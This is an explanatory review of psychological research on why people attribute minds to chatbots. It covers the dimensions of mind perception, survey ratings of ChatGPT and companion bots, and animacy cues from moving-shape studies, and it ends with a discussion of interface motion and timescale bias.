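# Which animation and animacy cues make chatbots seem to have minds

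## What it means to see a mind in a chatbot

Psychologists use the term "mind attribution" for treating something as having mental states such as intentions, thoughts or feelings. People attribute minds to one another, but also to pets, gods, cars, computers and, more recently, chatbots. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It converses well enough that users describe it in words they otherwise use only for people. Scientists disagree about whether any such system has a mind. That dispute is separate from the psychological question of which features of a chatbot lead people to treat it as if it had one.

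People may see minds in chatbots partly because of features that have little to do with language. Animacy is the appearance of being alive, which an object can have without seeming to think or feel. An animacy cue is an observable feature that produces this appearance, such as motion that an object starts by itself. Such cues can also lead people to see a mind, as when viewers of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel saw motives in a few moving geometric shapes. A text chatbot has no body to move, but it has pauses and typing indicators, and some versions add a voice or an animated face.

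### What "it wants to help" can mean

A user who gets help with a tax form from a chatbot might tell a friend that it "really wants to help". The user is attributing a mental state to the chatbot, but may not think it is alive. Attributing a mental state is different from perceiving animacy, which means seeing something as alive. A wind-up toy, for example, can look alive for a moment without anyone supposing that it wants anything. The word "wants" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the chatbot works towards a goal, which is a claim about agency, the capacity to plan and act, or that it feels a wish, which is a claim about experience, the capacity to feel.

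Anthropomorphism is broader than mind attribution because it covers any attribution of human characteristics, mental or otherwise, to something that is not human. A user who calls a chatbot "she" is anthropomorphising it, even if the user says nothing about its desires. Social presence is the sense of being with another social being. A user may feel less alone while talking to a chatbot without believing anything in particular about the software. Chatbot studies often measure social presence instead of mind attribution, and the two are easy to confuse when reading results.

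The remark may also imply very little about what the user believes. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) explains the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it acts according to its own mind. Someone who says that a chess program wants to trade queens is usually taking this stance to guess its next move.

### How many dimensions a mind has

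The distinction between agency and experience comes from online surveys reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Each survey presented 13 characters in 78 pairs and asked the same question about every pair, such as which character was more able to feel pain. The characters included a fetus, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities, and the researchers looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from character to character. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, formed the experience dimension, which accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings. The other seven, self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, formed the agency dimension, which accounted for another 8%.

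Although its share was small, agency mattered for moral judgment. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and only 0.22 with its experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with its experience (0.85) than with its agency (0.26). These results suggest that users will be more inclined to blame a chatbot if they think it plans, and to protect it if they think it feels.

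Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that results from this method are usually misread. Asking people to compare characters on one capacity at a time shows how they tell characters apart, but not which capacities they think belong together. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate one entity, initially a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The same three clusters emerged in all four of their studies, the last of which used 21 entities, from an adult to a stapler. "Body" included hunger, pain, tiredness and other physical sensations. "Heart" included guilt, pride, embarrassment and moral self-restraint, and "mind" included remembering, perceiving, communicating and making choices. When the team went back to comparing characters, they found agency and experience again, so both schemes can be right, because they describe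 different things.

The verb "wants" in the tax-form example spans these clusters. In the first of the four studies, "working toward a goal" belonged to mind and "having desires" to body, alongside hunger, while "having intentions" was spread fairly evenly over all three. Researchers who ask people whether a chatbot has goals will therefore get different answers from those who ask whether it has desires, though both may report their results as being about whether it "wants" things.

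Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, ran four studies and found one dimension rather than two, a single scale from no mind to highly developed mind. This held whether participants compared entities or capacities. The result is less surprising given that one dimension accounted for 88% of the variance in the original survey.

Two dimensions, experience and "intelligence", provisionally describe how people see minds in technology. A 2024 survey about ChatGPT found that these two were enough, and *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found the same two when 410 US adults rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. The 2025 result deserves some caution, since the researchers had picked ten of the states to represent intelligence and ten to represent experience.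 The list left out hunger, pain and tiredness, so a separate cluster of bodily states had little chance to appear. This may not matter much in practice, because hardly anyone thinks a chatbot gets hungry, and a capacity that everyone rates at the bottom of the scale cannot distinguish one rater from another.

### How much mind people report

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its 975 US participants each saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities, drawn from a pool of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency (making plans and working towards goals; self-control) and two about experience (pain; pleasure). An adult human scored 93.72 on agency and a rock 4.01. The AI systems scored between 21.85, for a robotic puppy called Jennie, and 39.42,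 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa did not differ reliably from one another. All three scored a little below the game-playing programs, the humanoid robot Sophia and a self-driving Tesla.

The AIs' scores for experience fell in a narrow range, from 4.86 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, a robot puppy. ChatGPT's score did not differ reliably from a rock's, and Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. Jennie's result is suggestive because it ranked last among the AIs on agency but first on experience. Ladak and colleagues attribute its experience score to its lifelike appearance combined with its social purpose. But Jennie differs from ChatGPT in many ways, and participants had only seen a photograph and read a blurb.

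Chatbots rated on their own score higher, at least for thinking. Colombatto and colleagues found mean ratings of 59.39 for intelligence and 12.25 for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, asked 470 people without AI expertise about language models, using 40 capacities grouped into body, heart and mind. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) has the most recent figures, from passers-by at fairs, shops and a museum who rated a Replika companion after talking to it for 15 minutes. The percentages below convert the different scales to a single one, where 0% is the lowest possible answer and 100% is the highest.

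| Survey | What people rated | Thinking and acting | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladak and colleagues | 14 AI systems, from a description | agency, 22–39% | experience, 5–17% |
| Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT | intelligence, 59% | experience, 11% |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models in general | mind, 61% | heart, 27%; body, 11% |
| Banks and Li | A Replika companion, after a chat | agency, 49% | experience, 22% |

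The difference between 39% and 59% comes mostly from the questions asked, since people are less willing to credit a chatbot with self-control and planning than with memory and communication. The 27% figure for heart also reflects emotion less than the label suggests, because Chen and colleagues put "doing computations" and "reasoning about things" in that category, and those were its two highest-rated items.

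In Banks and Li's experiment, conversation did not obviously change how much mind people saw in AI. Before the chat, participants rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards, they rated the companion they had chatted with at 3.92 and 2.29. The comparison is loose because the two sets of ratings are of different things. Ladak and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which reading three of ChatGPT's answers did raise ratings of its mind.

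The share of people who attribute consciousness to ChatGPT can depend heavily on the threshold used. In Colombatto and colleagues' sample, 57% gave ChatGPT some possibility of conscious experience, but the median rating was only 6 out of 100. The other 43% chose the lowest possible answer, up from 33% in the previous year's survey. In a representative US survey that Ladak and colleagues review, 10% of respondents said they believed ChatGPT was sentient when asked directly.

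### Impression, response and belief

All these numbers are based on what people say when asked to think about the question. The user with the tax form may have been in a different state of mind as the replies arrived. An automatic impression is the quick, unreflective sense that the chatbot is trying. A felt response is the emotion this impression produces, such as gratitude, or embarrassment at asking the same question a third time. A considered belief is what the user would say, on reflection, if asked whether software has wishes. A user can have the impression and feel grateful, yet sincerely say that software has no wishes.

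Researchers have reported this split for decades. Koban and Banks cite earlier findings that people denied machines have minds right after treating them socially. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which users kept attributing beliefs and intentions to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. Banks and Li suggest that people may see a mind in a machine during an interaction and deny it outside the interaction.

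Koban and Banks distinguished mind perception, how far people think a robot has particular capacities, from mind ascription, the explicit verdict that it has a mind. Their data came from six earlier studies with 967 participants, all of whom had watched or met the same humanoid robot, "Ray", whose behaviour a hidden operator controlled. Participants rated Ray on 20 capacities, from 1 to 7, and then answered yes or no to whether Ray had a mind. Between 38% and 70% said yes, depending on the study.

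Feeling was the capacity most strongly linked to a yes. Each additional point on the emotion scale, with the other ratings held equal, multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. Perceiving, moving and communicating had a weaker link (a factor of 1.40), and the researchers detected no link for social and moral reasoning. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar pattern for ChatGPT, with people's ratings of its consciousness more closely related to their ratings of its experience than to those of its intelligence.

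The link between seeing feeling in Ray and ascribing a mind to it may not be causal. Participants gave both answers in the same session, and Koban and Banks point out that someone who had already decided that Ray had a mind might have raised their emotion ratings to match. The link also holds between people within a study but not across studies. The study with the most yes answers, 70%, had one of the lowest average emotion ratings, 2.68 out of 7, so many people evidently said that Ray had a mind while doubting that it felt much. Ray also has a face, a voice and a body, so the figures for a text chatbot could well be different.

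### Why the same chatbot seems minded to one person and not another

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that how much people anthropomorphise depends on three things. The first is their knowledge of humans, which they apply to anything that brings humans to mind. The second is the wish to understand and predict what is going on around them (effectance motivation). The third is the wish for company. People should therefore anthropomorphise more when a thing resembles a person, when they badly need to anticipate its behaviour, and when they are lonely.

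*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports that chronically lonely people anthropomorphise pets and gadgets more than others do, and that people made to feel lonely in experiments described their pets as more humanlike. The paper also includes the first direct tests of whether wanting to predict a nonhuman agent's behaviour leads people to anthropomorphise it. Four studies made an agent seem less predictable, and a fifth rewarded people for forecasting its behaviour accurately. Anthropomorphism increased in all five. A final study tested the reverse effect and found that anthropomorphising a thing made it seem easier to understand.

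In this theory, animacy cues work mainly through knowledge, by making a chatbot resemble something alive, but that knowledge can also come from other sources. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions, and others a video that presented them as machines or as tools. The companion video raised the average rating over all 40 capacities to 3.37 out of 7, against 2.89 among people who saw no video. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports that the same team repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and found the effect again. The chatbots' behaviour did not differ between groups. If a product gains a voice and is described as "your companion" in the same release, the description could therefore be the reason people see more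 of a mind in it.

### Measuring it, and when to call a cue reliable

The oldest method is to ask people to describe what they saw, then count the mental words they use. It captures spontaneous impressions, but people can use words such as "wants" without meaning them literally, and talkative people use more of them. Waytz and colleagues raise the problem of talkativeness about an experiment on moving marbles. Participants who had no control over the marbles used more anthropomorphic language about them, but they may simply have had more to say.

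Rating scales standardize the wording and allow comparison, and most of the figures above come from them. Their weakness is that respondents have to reflect on their answers. Koban and Banks note that a blunt yes-or-no question draws more on how people interpret their experience than on the experience itself, and a user embarrassed about thanking a machine can tick the lowest box. Scales also measure only what researchers include, as the missing hunger item shows.

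In performance tasks, researchers infer people's impressions from what they do instead of asking them. They might test whether people predict an agent's behaviour from what it could know, or whether they take its advice. Colombatto and colleagues had participants guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to change their answer on its advice (−0.10). Ratings of its intelligence did predict taking the advice. A behavioural measure can therefore capture a real impression without showing whether people see a mind in the chatbot, because following its advice may reflect only how competent they think it is.

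A cue should pass three tests before anyone calls it reliable. The first is that researchers have varied the cue while keeping everything else the same. An early study of people's wish to predict behaviour found that they anthropomorphised an unpredictable dog more than a predictable one. But the study used two different dogs, and Waytz and colleagues concede that one may have been more attractive. Comparing Jennie with ChatGPT has the same flaw to a greater degree, because they differ in more ways.

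The result must also appear in more than one experiment, preferably with new participants and a different system. The result of a single experiment on one chatbot may depend more on that chatbot, or on the year it was run, than on the cue.

The study must also measure whether people perceive a mind in the chatbot. Chatbot studies are most likely to fall short here, because they often measure liking, trust, social presence or perceived quality instead. Those measures are easier to justify to a product team, and they all tend to improve when a system becomes more pleasant to use. If a study finds that a typing indicator makes people enjoy a conversation more, it still has to ask them about mind, such as whether the chatbot seemed to want anything.

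## Motion that makes simple shapes look alive

*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel cut the figures out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and photographed them frame by frame, moving them slightly between exposures. The large triangle is inside the rectangle, or "house", when the small triangle and the disc appear. It comes out and fights the small triangle, and the disc slips into the house. The large triangle follows the disc inside and chases it from corner to corner until the small triangle opens the door. The disc escapes and leaves the screen with the small triangle, and the large triangle hits the walls until they break. Heider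 and Simmel also use a few words like "chases" and "escapes", which go beyond the geometry, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and were asked only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, typically about a man whose girl turns up with a rival. The woman who didn't describe the shapes as living things wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle and a circle leaving through an opening, but towards the end even she called the large triangle "he".

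Before showing the film to a second group of 36, Heider and Simmel told them to interpret the movements as the actions of people. Their answers are not evidence that the shapes look alive, because the instruction assumed it, but they largely agreed about the shapes' characters without being told which one was the bully. Thirty-five used a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 27 described the disc as fearful, timid or dependent. Half thought that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

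A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described the actions of people, but their stories had little in common. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, the triangles were parents arguing over a child. Reversing the film scrambles causes and effects, but the shapes still move by themselves, so the impression of living things does not seem to depend on a coherent plot.

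Heider and Simmel's explanation was that viewers look for the origin of each movement. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, but the shapes often move alone, so viewers saw the shapes push and pull the door, never the reverse. If the door had moved alone and the triangle had not, they argued, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. The same reasoning applies when two shapes move in single file. Viewers who take the front shape as the origin see it leading, and those who take the back shape as the origin see it chasing.

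Other films produce the same effect as this one. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes 32 new videos, made 75 years later and tested on 66 people. Torabian and Grossman (2023) report in *When shapes are more than shapes* that these clips, only 13 to 23 seconds long, conveyed rich stories about much more than fights. But films like these contain many cues at once, and their animators usually have a story in mind, so researchers had to isolate individual movements to find out which ones matter.

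### Self-started motion

Movement without an outside push is a strong cue that something is alive. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, traces the first systematic work on this to the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, who showed people rectangles that stretched and contracted as they crossed a screen. His viewers spontaneously described an animal crawling. The usual explanation is that an object that starts moving on its own appears to have an energy source inside it.

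On this account, other movements that seem to need an inner source of energy should also look alive, and several do. Parovel describes experiments in which a disc falls and rises again, one or more times. Viewers see an ordinary bounce if the rebound is physically plausible, but they tend to see the disc jump if it clearly gains energy over several cycles. Dots that rise look alive more often than dots that fall at the same speed.

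Some of the researchers Parovel reviews have pointed out that self-started motion is still ambiguous. A parked car can pull away without anything touching it, and a leaf can lift off the pavement in an unseen wind. The cue therefore works best when other features of the movement rule out a hidden push or an engine.

### Changes of speed and direction

Tremoulet and Feldman (2000) showed viewers a single small object crossing an empty screen. The object changed speed, direction or both as it moved, and viewers rated it as more alive when the changes were larger. An object can evidently look somewhat alive without a second character or a story.

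However, as Parovel notes, ratings of this kind cannot separate what people see from what they conclude by reasoning about it. Viewers could also guess what the experimenters expected. If the dots differ mainly in how sharply they turn or speed up, a person who rates them one after another may give the sharper turns higher numbers without having seen any of the dots as alive.

A later experiment, *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli* (Schultz and Bülthoff, 2013), used more natural movement. A white dot moved either like a fly, changing direction smoothly but unpredictably, or like a leaf driven by bursts of simulated wind. Fifty-six people watched 30 clips of each kind, each lasting 3.3 seconds, and answered yes or no to whether the dot was animate. Thirty-eight people reliably judged the fly more animate, five reliably judged the leaf more animate,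 and 13 showed no reliable difference. When Schultz and Bülthoff blended the two kinds of movement in varying proportions, the judgments shifted gradually with the blend.

The leaf changed speed more abruptly and by larger amounts than the fly, yet most people found it less alive. Sudden acceleration is therefore not enough to make something look alive if an outside force seems to cause it. Several participants said afterwards that they had decided by asking themselves whether the thing was moving or something was moving it. The problem of guessing remains, however, because Schultz and Bülthoff had told everyone in advance that half of the objects would be animate. The experiment shows that people can sort movements into living and non-living, but not that they would have thought of life unprompted.

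A moving shape can look less alive when its motion has a visible cause. In one set of displays, a dot changed course just as it reached a stationary rectangle, and viewers tended not to see the change as intentional, even though the same path looked animate on an empty screen. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that surroundings could also strengthen the impression of life. In their three experiments, judgments of whether the object was alive rose and fell with judgments of whether it was acting intentionally. They concluded that seeing something as alive involves, and may require, attributing some minimal mental capacity to it.

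If that conclusion is right, seeing a moving shape as alive is very close to seeing it as having a mind. But the evidence is a correlation between two judgments, and it fits the opposite order just as well, because people may first see the dot as alive and then suppose that it meant to turn. The minimal capacity in question, having a destination, is also far from the feelings or thoughts that researchers ask about in surveys on chatbots.

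### Alignment of body with heading

Most animals face the way they are going. In their 2000 study, Tremoulet and Feldman tested whether doing so makes a shape look more alive by replacing the dot with a short line. According to Torabian and Grossman, the line looked more alive when it turned to match its new direction than when it changed direction without turning. A circle following the same path also looked less alive than the turning line, presumably because a circle has no front.

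A shape can seem to have a goal simply because of the direction it points. In displays that produce the "wolfpack effect", several arrows move at random but always point at the same target. Viewers see the arrows as intent on the target, like wolves around a sheep, although the arrows' paths are unrelated to it. Torabian and Grossman compare this to how a person's gaze reveals what they are attending to.

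Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, cite earlier work with pairs of triangles, which have an obvious front. The triangles looked social when they moved as if chasing or fighting, but not when they drifted as if floating in space. A front seems to strengthen an impression of purpose that movement, or at least a constant orientation towards something, has already suggested.

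### Pursuit of a goal

When a shape moves toward a target and keeps following it as the target moves, viewers can see a reason for its movement. Parovel describes an experiment in which children and adults watched unfamiliar blobs follow similar paths and identified them as living organisms if the movement was directed at a goal. Even when no goal was visible, viewers of self-propelled shapes often assumed there was one off the screen.

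Timing can change why a shape seems to move. In another of Michotte's displays, one square moves in a straight line up to another and stops, and the other then moves off in a straight line. If the second square leaves at once, viewers see a collision. If it waits more than about 140 milliseconds, they no longer see the first square push it. In a later variation, the second square sets off before the first arrives and moves much faster. Viewers then say that it is running away, and sometimes that it is afraid.

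Children recognise goals before they recognise beliefs. According to Torabian and Grossman, three-month-old babies who have watched a box repeatedly approach a cone pay more attention if the box then approaches something else. Later in their first year, infants expect a shape to take an efficient route. After watching one shape go round a wall to reach another, they expect it to go straight there once the wall is gone. Some psychologists think infants of this age connect an action with its purpose and physical surroundings without attributing mental states, such as beliefs or desires, to the shape. Others call this a form of mind-reading. The same disagreement applies to adults, because someone who says "the dot is trying to reach the door" may be summarising the dot's path or attributing a mental state to it.

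Viewers seem to need more of a story before they attribute feelings to shapes. In one scene of Heider and Simmel's film, the disc and the small triangle circle around each other and touch. Eight of the 36 viewers who answered questions about it wrote that the two shapes were happy or elated. Heider and Simmel thought this interpretation came largely from what had just happened, when the large triangle was locked in the house and the other two were together again. Similarly, after a scene in which the others got away, 34 viewers attributed the breaking of the walls to anger and frustration. The questions encouraged such answers by referring to the shapes as people. Of the dimensions of mind that psychologists describe, pursuit alone suggests agency, and viewers infer experience once they know what the shape has won or lost.

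### Measuring what people see in a chase

If viewers can guess what a rating scale is for, a task in which guessing doesn't help is a better test. In 2009 the psychologists Gao, Newman and Scholl described two such tasks. Both show a screen full of identical moving discs, where one disc (the "wolf") may be chasing another (the "sheep").

In the Find-the-Chase task, viewers watch identical discs and use only their movements to detect whether one disc, the "wolf", is chasing another, the "sheep". Viewers might succeed without seeing a chase, by noticing that two discs tend to turn at the same moments. In a control display, the wolf therefore pursues an invisible sheep, while a visible disc copies the sheep's path rotated by 180 degrees, moving down and left whenever the sheep moves up and right. The wolf and the visible disc still tend to turn at the same moments, but neither is chasing the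 other.

The experimenters then varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep by changing the "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf may stray from the straight line towards the sheep. At a subtlety of 0°, the wolf always heads directly for the sheep. At 30°, it can head up to 30° to either side of that line, and above 90° it can occasionally move away.

A wolf can stray well off the direct line to the sheep and still make good progress. Suppose that every heading within the limits is equally likely and that the sheep stays put at some distance. A step at an angle *a* from the direct line then brings the wolf closer by about cos *a* times the length of the step. Averaged over all headings up to θ on either side, this comes to sin θ / θ, with θ in radians. With a limit of 30°, the wolf makes about 95% of the progress it would make by heading straight for the sheep. With a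 limit of 60° it makes about 83%, and with 90° about 64%.

Parovel reports that viewers could not detect a chase when subtlety rose above 30°, even though the wolf was still doing a good deal of actual chasing. People therefore see a chase in far fewer cases than would ordinarily count as pursuit. Gao, Newman and Scholl called the kind that escapes notice "stalking". The impression of a chase depends on how direct the approach looks from moment to moment, and whether the wolf closes the distance does not predict it well.

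In the Don't-Get-Caught task, the participant steers the sheep and tries to avoid the wolf, which again looks like all the other discs. Wanting to please the experimenter doesn't help, because nobody can deliberately avoid a wolf they haven't identified. Participants escaped more successfully when the shapes were darts, which point where they are going, than when they were discs. This supports the finding about alignment without relying on anyone's opinion.

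Gao and Scholl used the same game in *Chasing vs. Stalking* (2011) to test what disrupts the impression of pursuit. They interrupted the wolf's pursuit with periods in which it stood still, jiggled on the spot or moved about at random, and the distractors behaved in similar ways. Standing still and jiggling did little to impair detection. Random movement made the wolf much harder to detect, but only when it came in long stretches rather than in short bursts scattered through the pursuit. Viewers apparently treat a long stretch of random movement, but not a pause, as evidence against pursuit.

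These tasks are more trustworthy than ratings, but they measure less. A participant who evades the wolf has worked out which disc is approaching, and a simple tracking program could do the same without attributing a mind to anything. The tasks are good evidence that people are sensitive to chasing, but researchers still have to ask participants whether the wolf also seems to want the sheep.

### What newborns and infants notice

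If babies respond to these movements before they have had time to learn about animals, some of the sensitivity must be innate. In *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021) tested 48 babies who were, on average, less than two days old. Each baby saw two objects moving at the same time, one at a constant speed. The babies showed no preference when the other object suddenly sped up, in the first experiment, or slowed down, in the second. In the third, it sped up and then returned to its original speed, and 11 of 13 babies looked at it for longer. In the fourth, it slowed down and then sped up, and the babies again showed no preference.

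The third result is modest. The babies spent 55% of their looking time on the changing object, where 50% would mean no preference. Each experiment had between 11 and 13 babies, too few to rule out a weak preference in the other three, and Di Giorgio and colleagues advise caution about the null results. Other findings make the third result more credible. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that newborns preferred an object they saw start from rest to one that was already moving when it appeared. Newly hatched chicks also prefer objects that change speed, unless a screen hides the moment of change.

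Newborns may prefer to look at certain movements without seeing the moving things as alive, and two-day-olds can't tell us what they see. Di Giorgio and colleagues therefore describe these preferences as building blocks. They favour the view that babies are born with a bias towards certain movements, which directs their attention to things from which they can learn what animals are like.

By seven months, infants associate different kinds of movement with animals and vehicles. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, Träuble, Pauen and Poulin-Dubois (2014) showed 35 infants pictures of an animal and a vehicle, such as a dog and a truck. A translucent screen then covered both, making them look like identical grey shadows. One shadow crossed the display in a straight line at a constant speed or with several changes of speed and direction, always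 facing the way it was going. When the object came into view, 30 of the 35 infants looked longer on average if it did not match the movement, for example if a truck appeared after the shadow had changed speed and direction. The average looking time was 4.5 seconds for mismatches and 3.2 seconds for matches.

This is better evidence that infants perceive animacy than the newborn studies provide, because these infants seem to have expected an animal. But by seven months, infants have had time to watch people, and perhaps pets, change direction many times. The newborn and chick results suggest that attention to some of these movements needs no experience, but infants could well learn to associate the movements with animals.

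### How automatic the perception is

In *Perceptual causality and animacy*, Scholl and Tremoulet (2000) make the influential proposal that the visual system works out which things are alive in much the same way as it works out their three-dimensional shape. Parovel defends this position and describes the perception of animacy as fast, automatic and irresistible. Heider and Simmel had used "perception" more broadly, to mean every cognitive process that follows stimulation of the senses, which includes reasoning about what one has seen.

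Part of the disagreement arises because "automatic" can mean that the impression comes unprompted, that it persists when viewers know the shapes aren't alive, or that it takes no attention. There is good evidence that it comes unprompted, since 33 of Heider and Simmel's first 34 viewers wrote about living things when asked only what had happened. It also persists in adults who know they are looking at shapes on a screen. They still see a chase, much as people still see a visual illusion after someone has explained it.

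The claim that perceiving animacy takes no attention has less support. Meyerhoff and colleagues tested it in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* (2013) by adding more distractors to displays that contained a chase. A red dot among green ones seems to pop out, and viewers find it just as quickly however many green dots there are. But viewers took longer to find a chase, and were less accurate, as the number of objects grew. Each added object slowed them down twice as much as it did when they were looking for objects of identical colour. The comparison is fair in that both tasks involve finding a match between objects, but colours are visible at once while a chase takes time to unfold, which may account for some of the extra delay.

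Schultz and Bülthoff's results support the same conclusion. When participants did a second task at the same time, the difference between the fly and the leaf shrank but did not disappear. Torabian and Grossman review a similar dispute about how people judge whether two shapes are interacting. One computer model predicted people's judgments from movement alone, without representing any goals. Other researchers found that judgments differed between films shown forwards and backwards, and concluded that reasoning about the story also contributes.

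These findings suggest that people have to pay attention to a moving shape to see it as alive, but that once they do, they find it hard not to see it that way. A moving shape at the side of the screen may therefore not seem alive to a user who is busy with something else.

### Differences between viewers

Individual responses vary a good deal around the average. In the experiment with the fly and the leaf, almost a third of the participants saw no reliable difference or saw a difference in the opposite direction. Varrier and colleagues studied this variation. They made clips of one disc chasing another with seven degrees of directness, and asked people to rate each clip on a sliding scale from "moving independently" to "chasing". In a second task, the discs charged at each other at seven different speeds, and the scale ran from "playing" to "fighting". Neither task had wrong answers. The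 researchers plotted each person's answers against the directness or the speed, and called the result a "social tuning curve".

The movements influenced everybody's answers, but the shape of the curve differed from person to person. People who repeated the chasing task about ten weeks later, or the playing and fighting task about a month later, produced curves much like their first ones. The differences between people correlated with social and emotional traits. In *Chasing the supernatural*, Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) also report a correlation between perceiving animacy in moving shapes and having had spiritual experiences. These correlations don't show whether such people see more in the movement itself or are readier to describe it in social terms, and Varrier and colleagues say that their scale measures both. Either way, a designer who tests an animation on a few colleagues will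 learn little about how other people will see it.

### What moves in a chatbot

The interface of a typical chatbot contains very little of this kind of motion. Most chatbots "stream" their replies, showing a few words at a time as the model produces them. This looks like movement from left to right, but each word stays where it first appeared. The stream never swerves, has no front, and moves only toward the end of the line. It also has a visible cause, since it starts after the user presses a button. Its motion is more like that of a train crossing a bridge than that of Schultz and Bülthoff's fly, though its pace may matter for other reasons.

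Some voice assistants show a glowing orb that swells and shrinks while the system listens or speaks. Changes of shape can make a drawn object look alive, as with Michotte's rectangles, which seemed to crawl as they stretched and contracted. But those rectangles also moved forward, as an animal does, while the orb pulses in place. It can't face the way it is moving or chase another object. If it swells with the sound of a voice, the user can also see that the voice is causing the movement.

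The case that combines the most cues is the cursor of an AI agent, a program that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Some of these agents show the pointer moving as they work. It starts moving without the user touching the mouse, changes direction, slows down and clicks a button. This combines self-started motion with changes of speed and movement toward one goal after another. It lacks alignment, because the ordinary arrow pointer keeps pointing up and to the left whichever way it moves, like the line that changed direction without turning. If an agent's cursor seems to have somebody behind it, the reason could be that people are used to seeing a colleague's pointer move during screen-sharing calls, rather than the motion itself.

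No published experiment appears to vary the motion of streaming text, an orb or an agent's cursor while keeping everything else the same, and then ask users about the system's mind. For now, any claim that these movements make a chatbot seem to have a mind is an extrapolation from studies of dots and triangles. There are reasons to expect a small effect. Tremoulet and Feldman's participants could judge the dots only by their movement, while a chatbot's users can also judge it by what it writes. Users who are reading the text may not attend to an orb. And a user who has just told an agent to book a table already knows the goal of the cursor's movements.

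A simple experiment could test whether a cursor's motion makes an agent seem to have a mind. Researchers could record an agent completing a task and replay the session with three different cursors. The first would jump from button to button, the second would glide in straight lines at a constant speed, and the third would accelerate, curve and turn to face its next target. The clicks, their timing and the words on the screen would be identical. Participants would then separately rate the agent's capacity to plan and its capacity to feel. If the research on chasing also applies to cursors, the third cursor should raise ratings for planning more than ratings for feeling.

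## Human pace, reply delays and typing indicators

The text in a chatbot's window hardly moves, but it takes time to appear, and people may use speed to judge whether something has a mind. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, proposed that people see the most mind in things that move at about human speed and less in things that move faster or slower, a tendency they called "timescale bias". For example, a plant turning towards a window looks inert, but it can seem to want the light in a time-lapse film.

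### Four tests of timescale bias

In the first test, a survey, 240 people each rated ten or eleven familiar things on how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. The things came from a pool of 22 that included wolves, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks. The further a thing's speed was from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups surveyed. Rocks and plants alone could have produced this result, so the researchers also looked only at creatures with brains. For these, a curve that peaked at middling speeds accounted for 37% of the variation in mind ratings, compared with 6% for a straight line. But people already have opinions about the minds of familiar animals, and those opinions may have little to do with speed.

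Morewedge and colleagues showed 63 students nine films of unfamiliar things: four robots, a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle, and toy figures, such as a plastic Godzilla, that walked or danced in stop-motion animation. Each film came in three versions. One matched the rhythm of human walking, one ran at 7% to 45% of that speed, and one ran 2.5 to 8 times as fast. Every student saw three films at each speed and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the thing seemed. The ratings were highest at human speed and lowest for the fast films.

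Changing a film's speed also changes its length. The fast films lasted 3 seconds on average, the human-speed films 26 seconds and the slow ones 88 seconds, so viewers of the fast films had very little footage to judge from. The slow stop-motion films also ran at one frame per second, which is closer to a slide show than to movement.

The third experiment avoided the slide-show problem by using film of real people on a city street. Forty-nine students watched pedestrians walk at roughly half the normal speed, at normal speed (about 1.35 metres per second) or at one and a half times that speed. They rated the people walking at normal speed highest, and this held even for the first pedestrian each student saw, before they could compare speeds. This time the slow walkers got the lowest ratings. But three of the four questions asked how competent, intelligent and smart the person seemed. The result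 was the same without the fourth question, about having a mind, so the experiment may show only that people who walk at normal speed look more capable.

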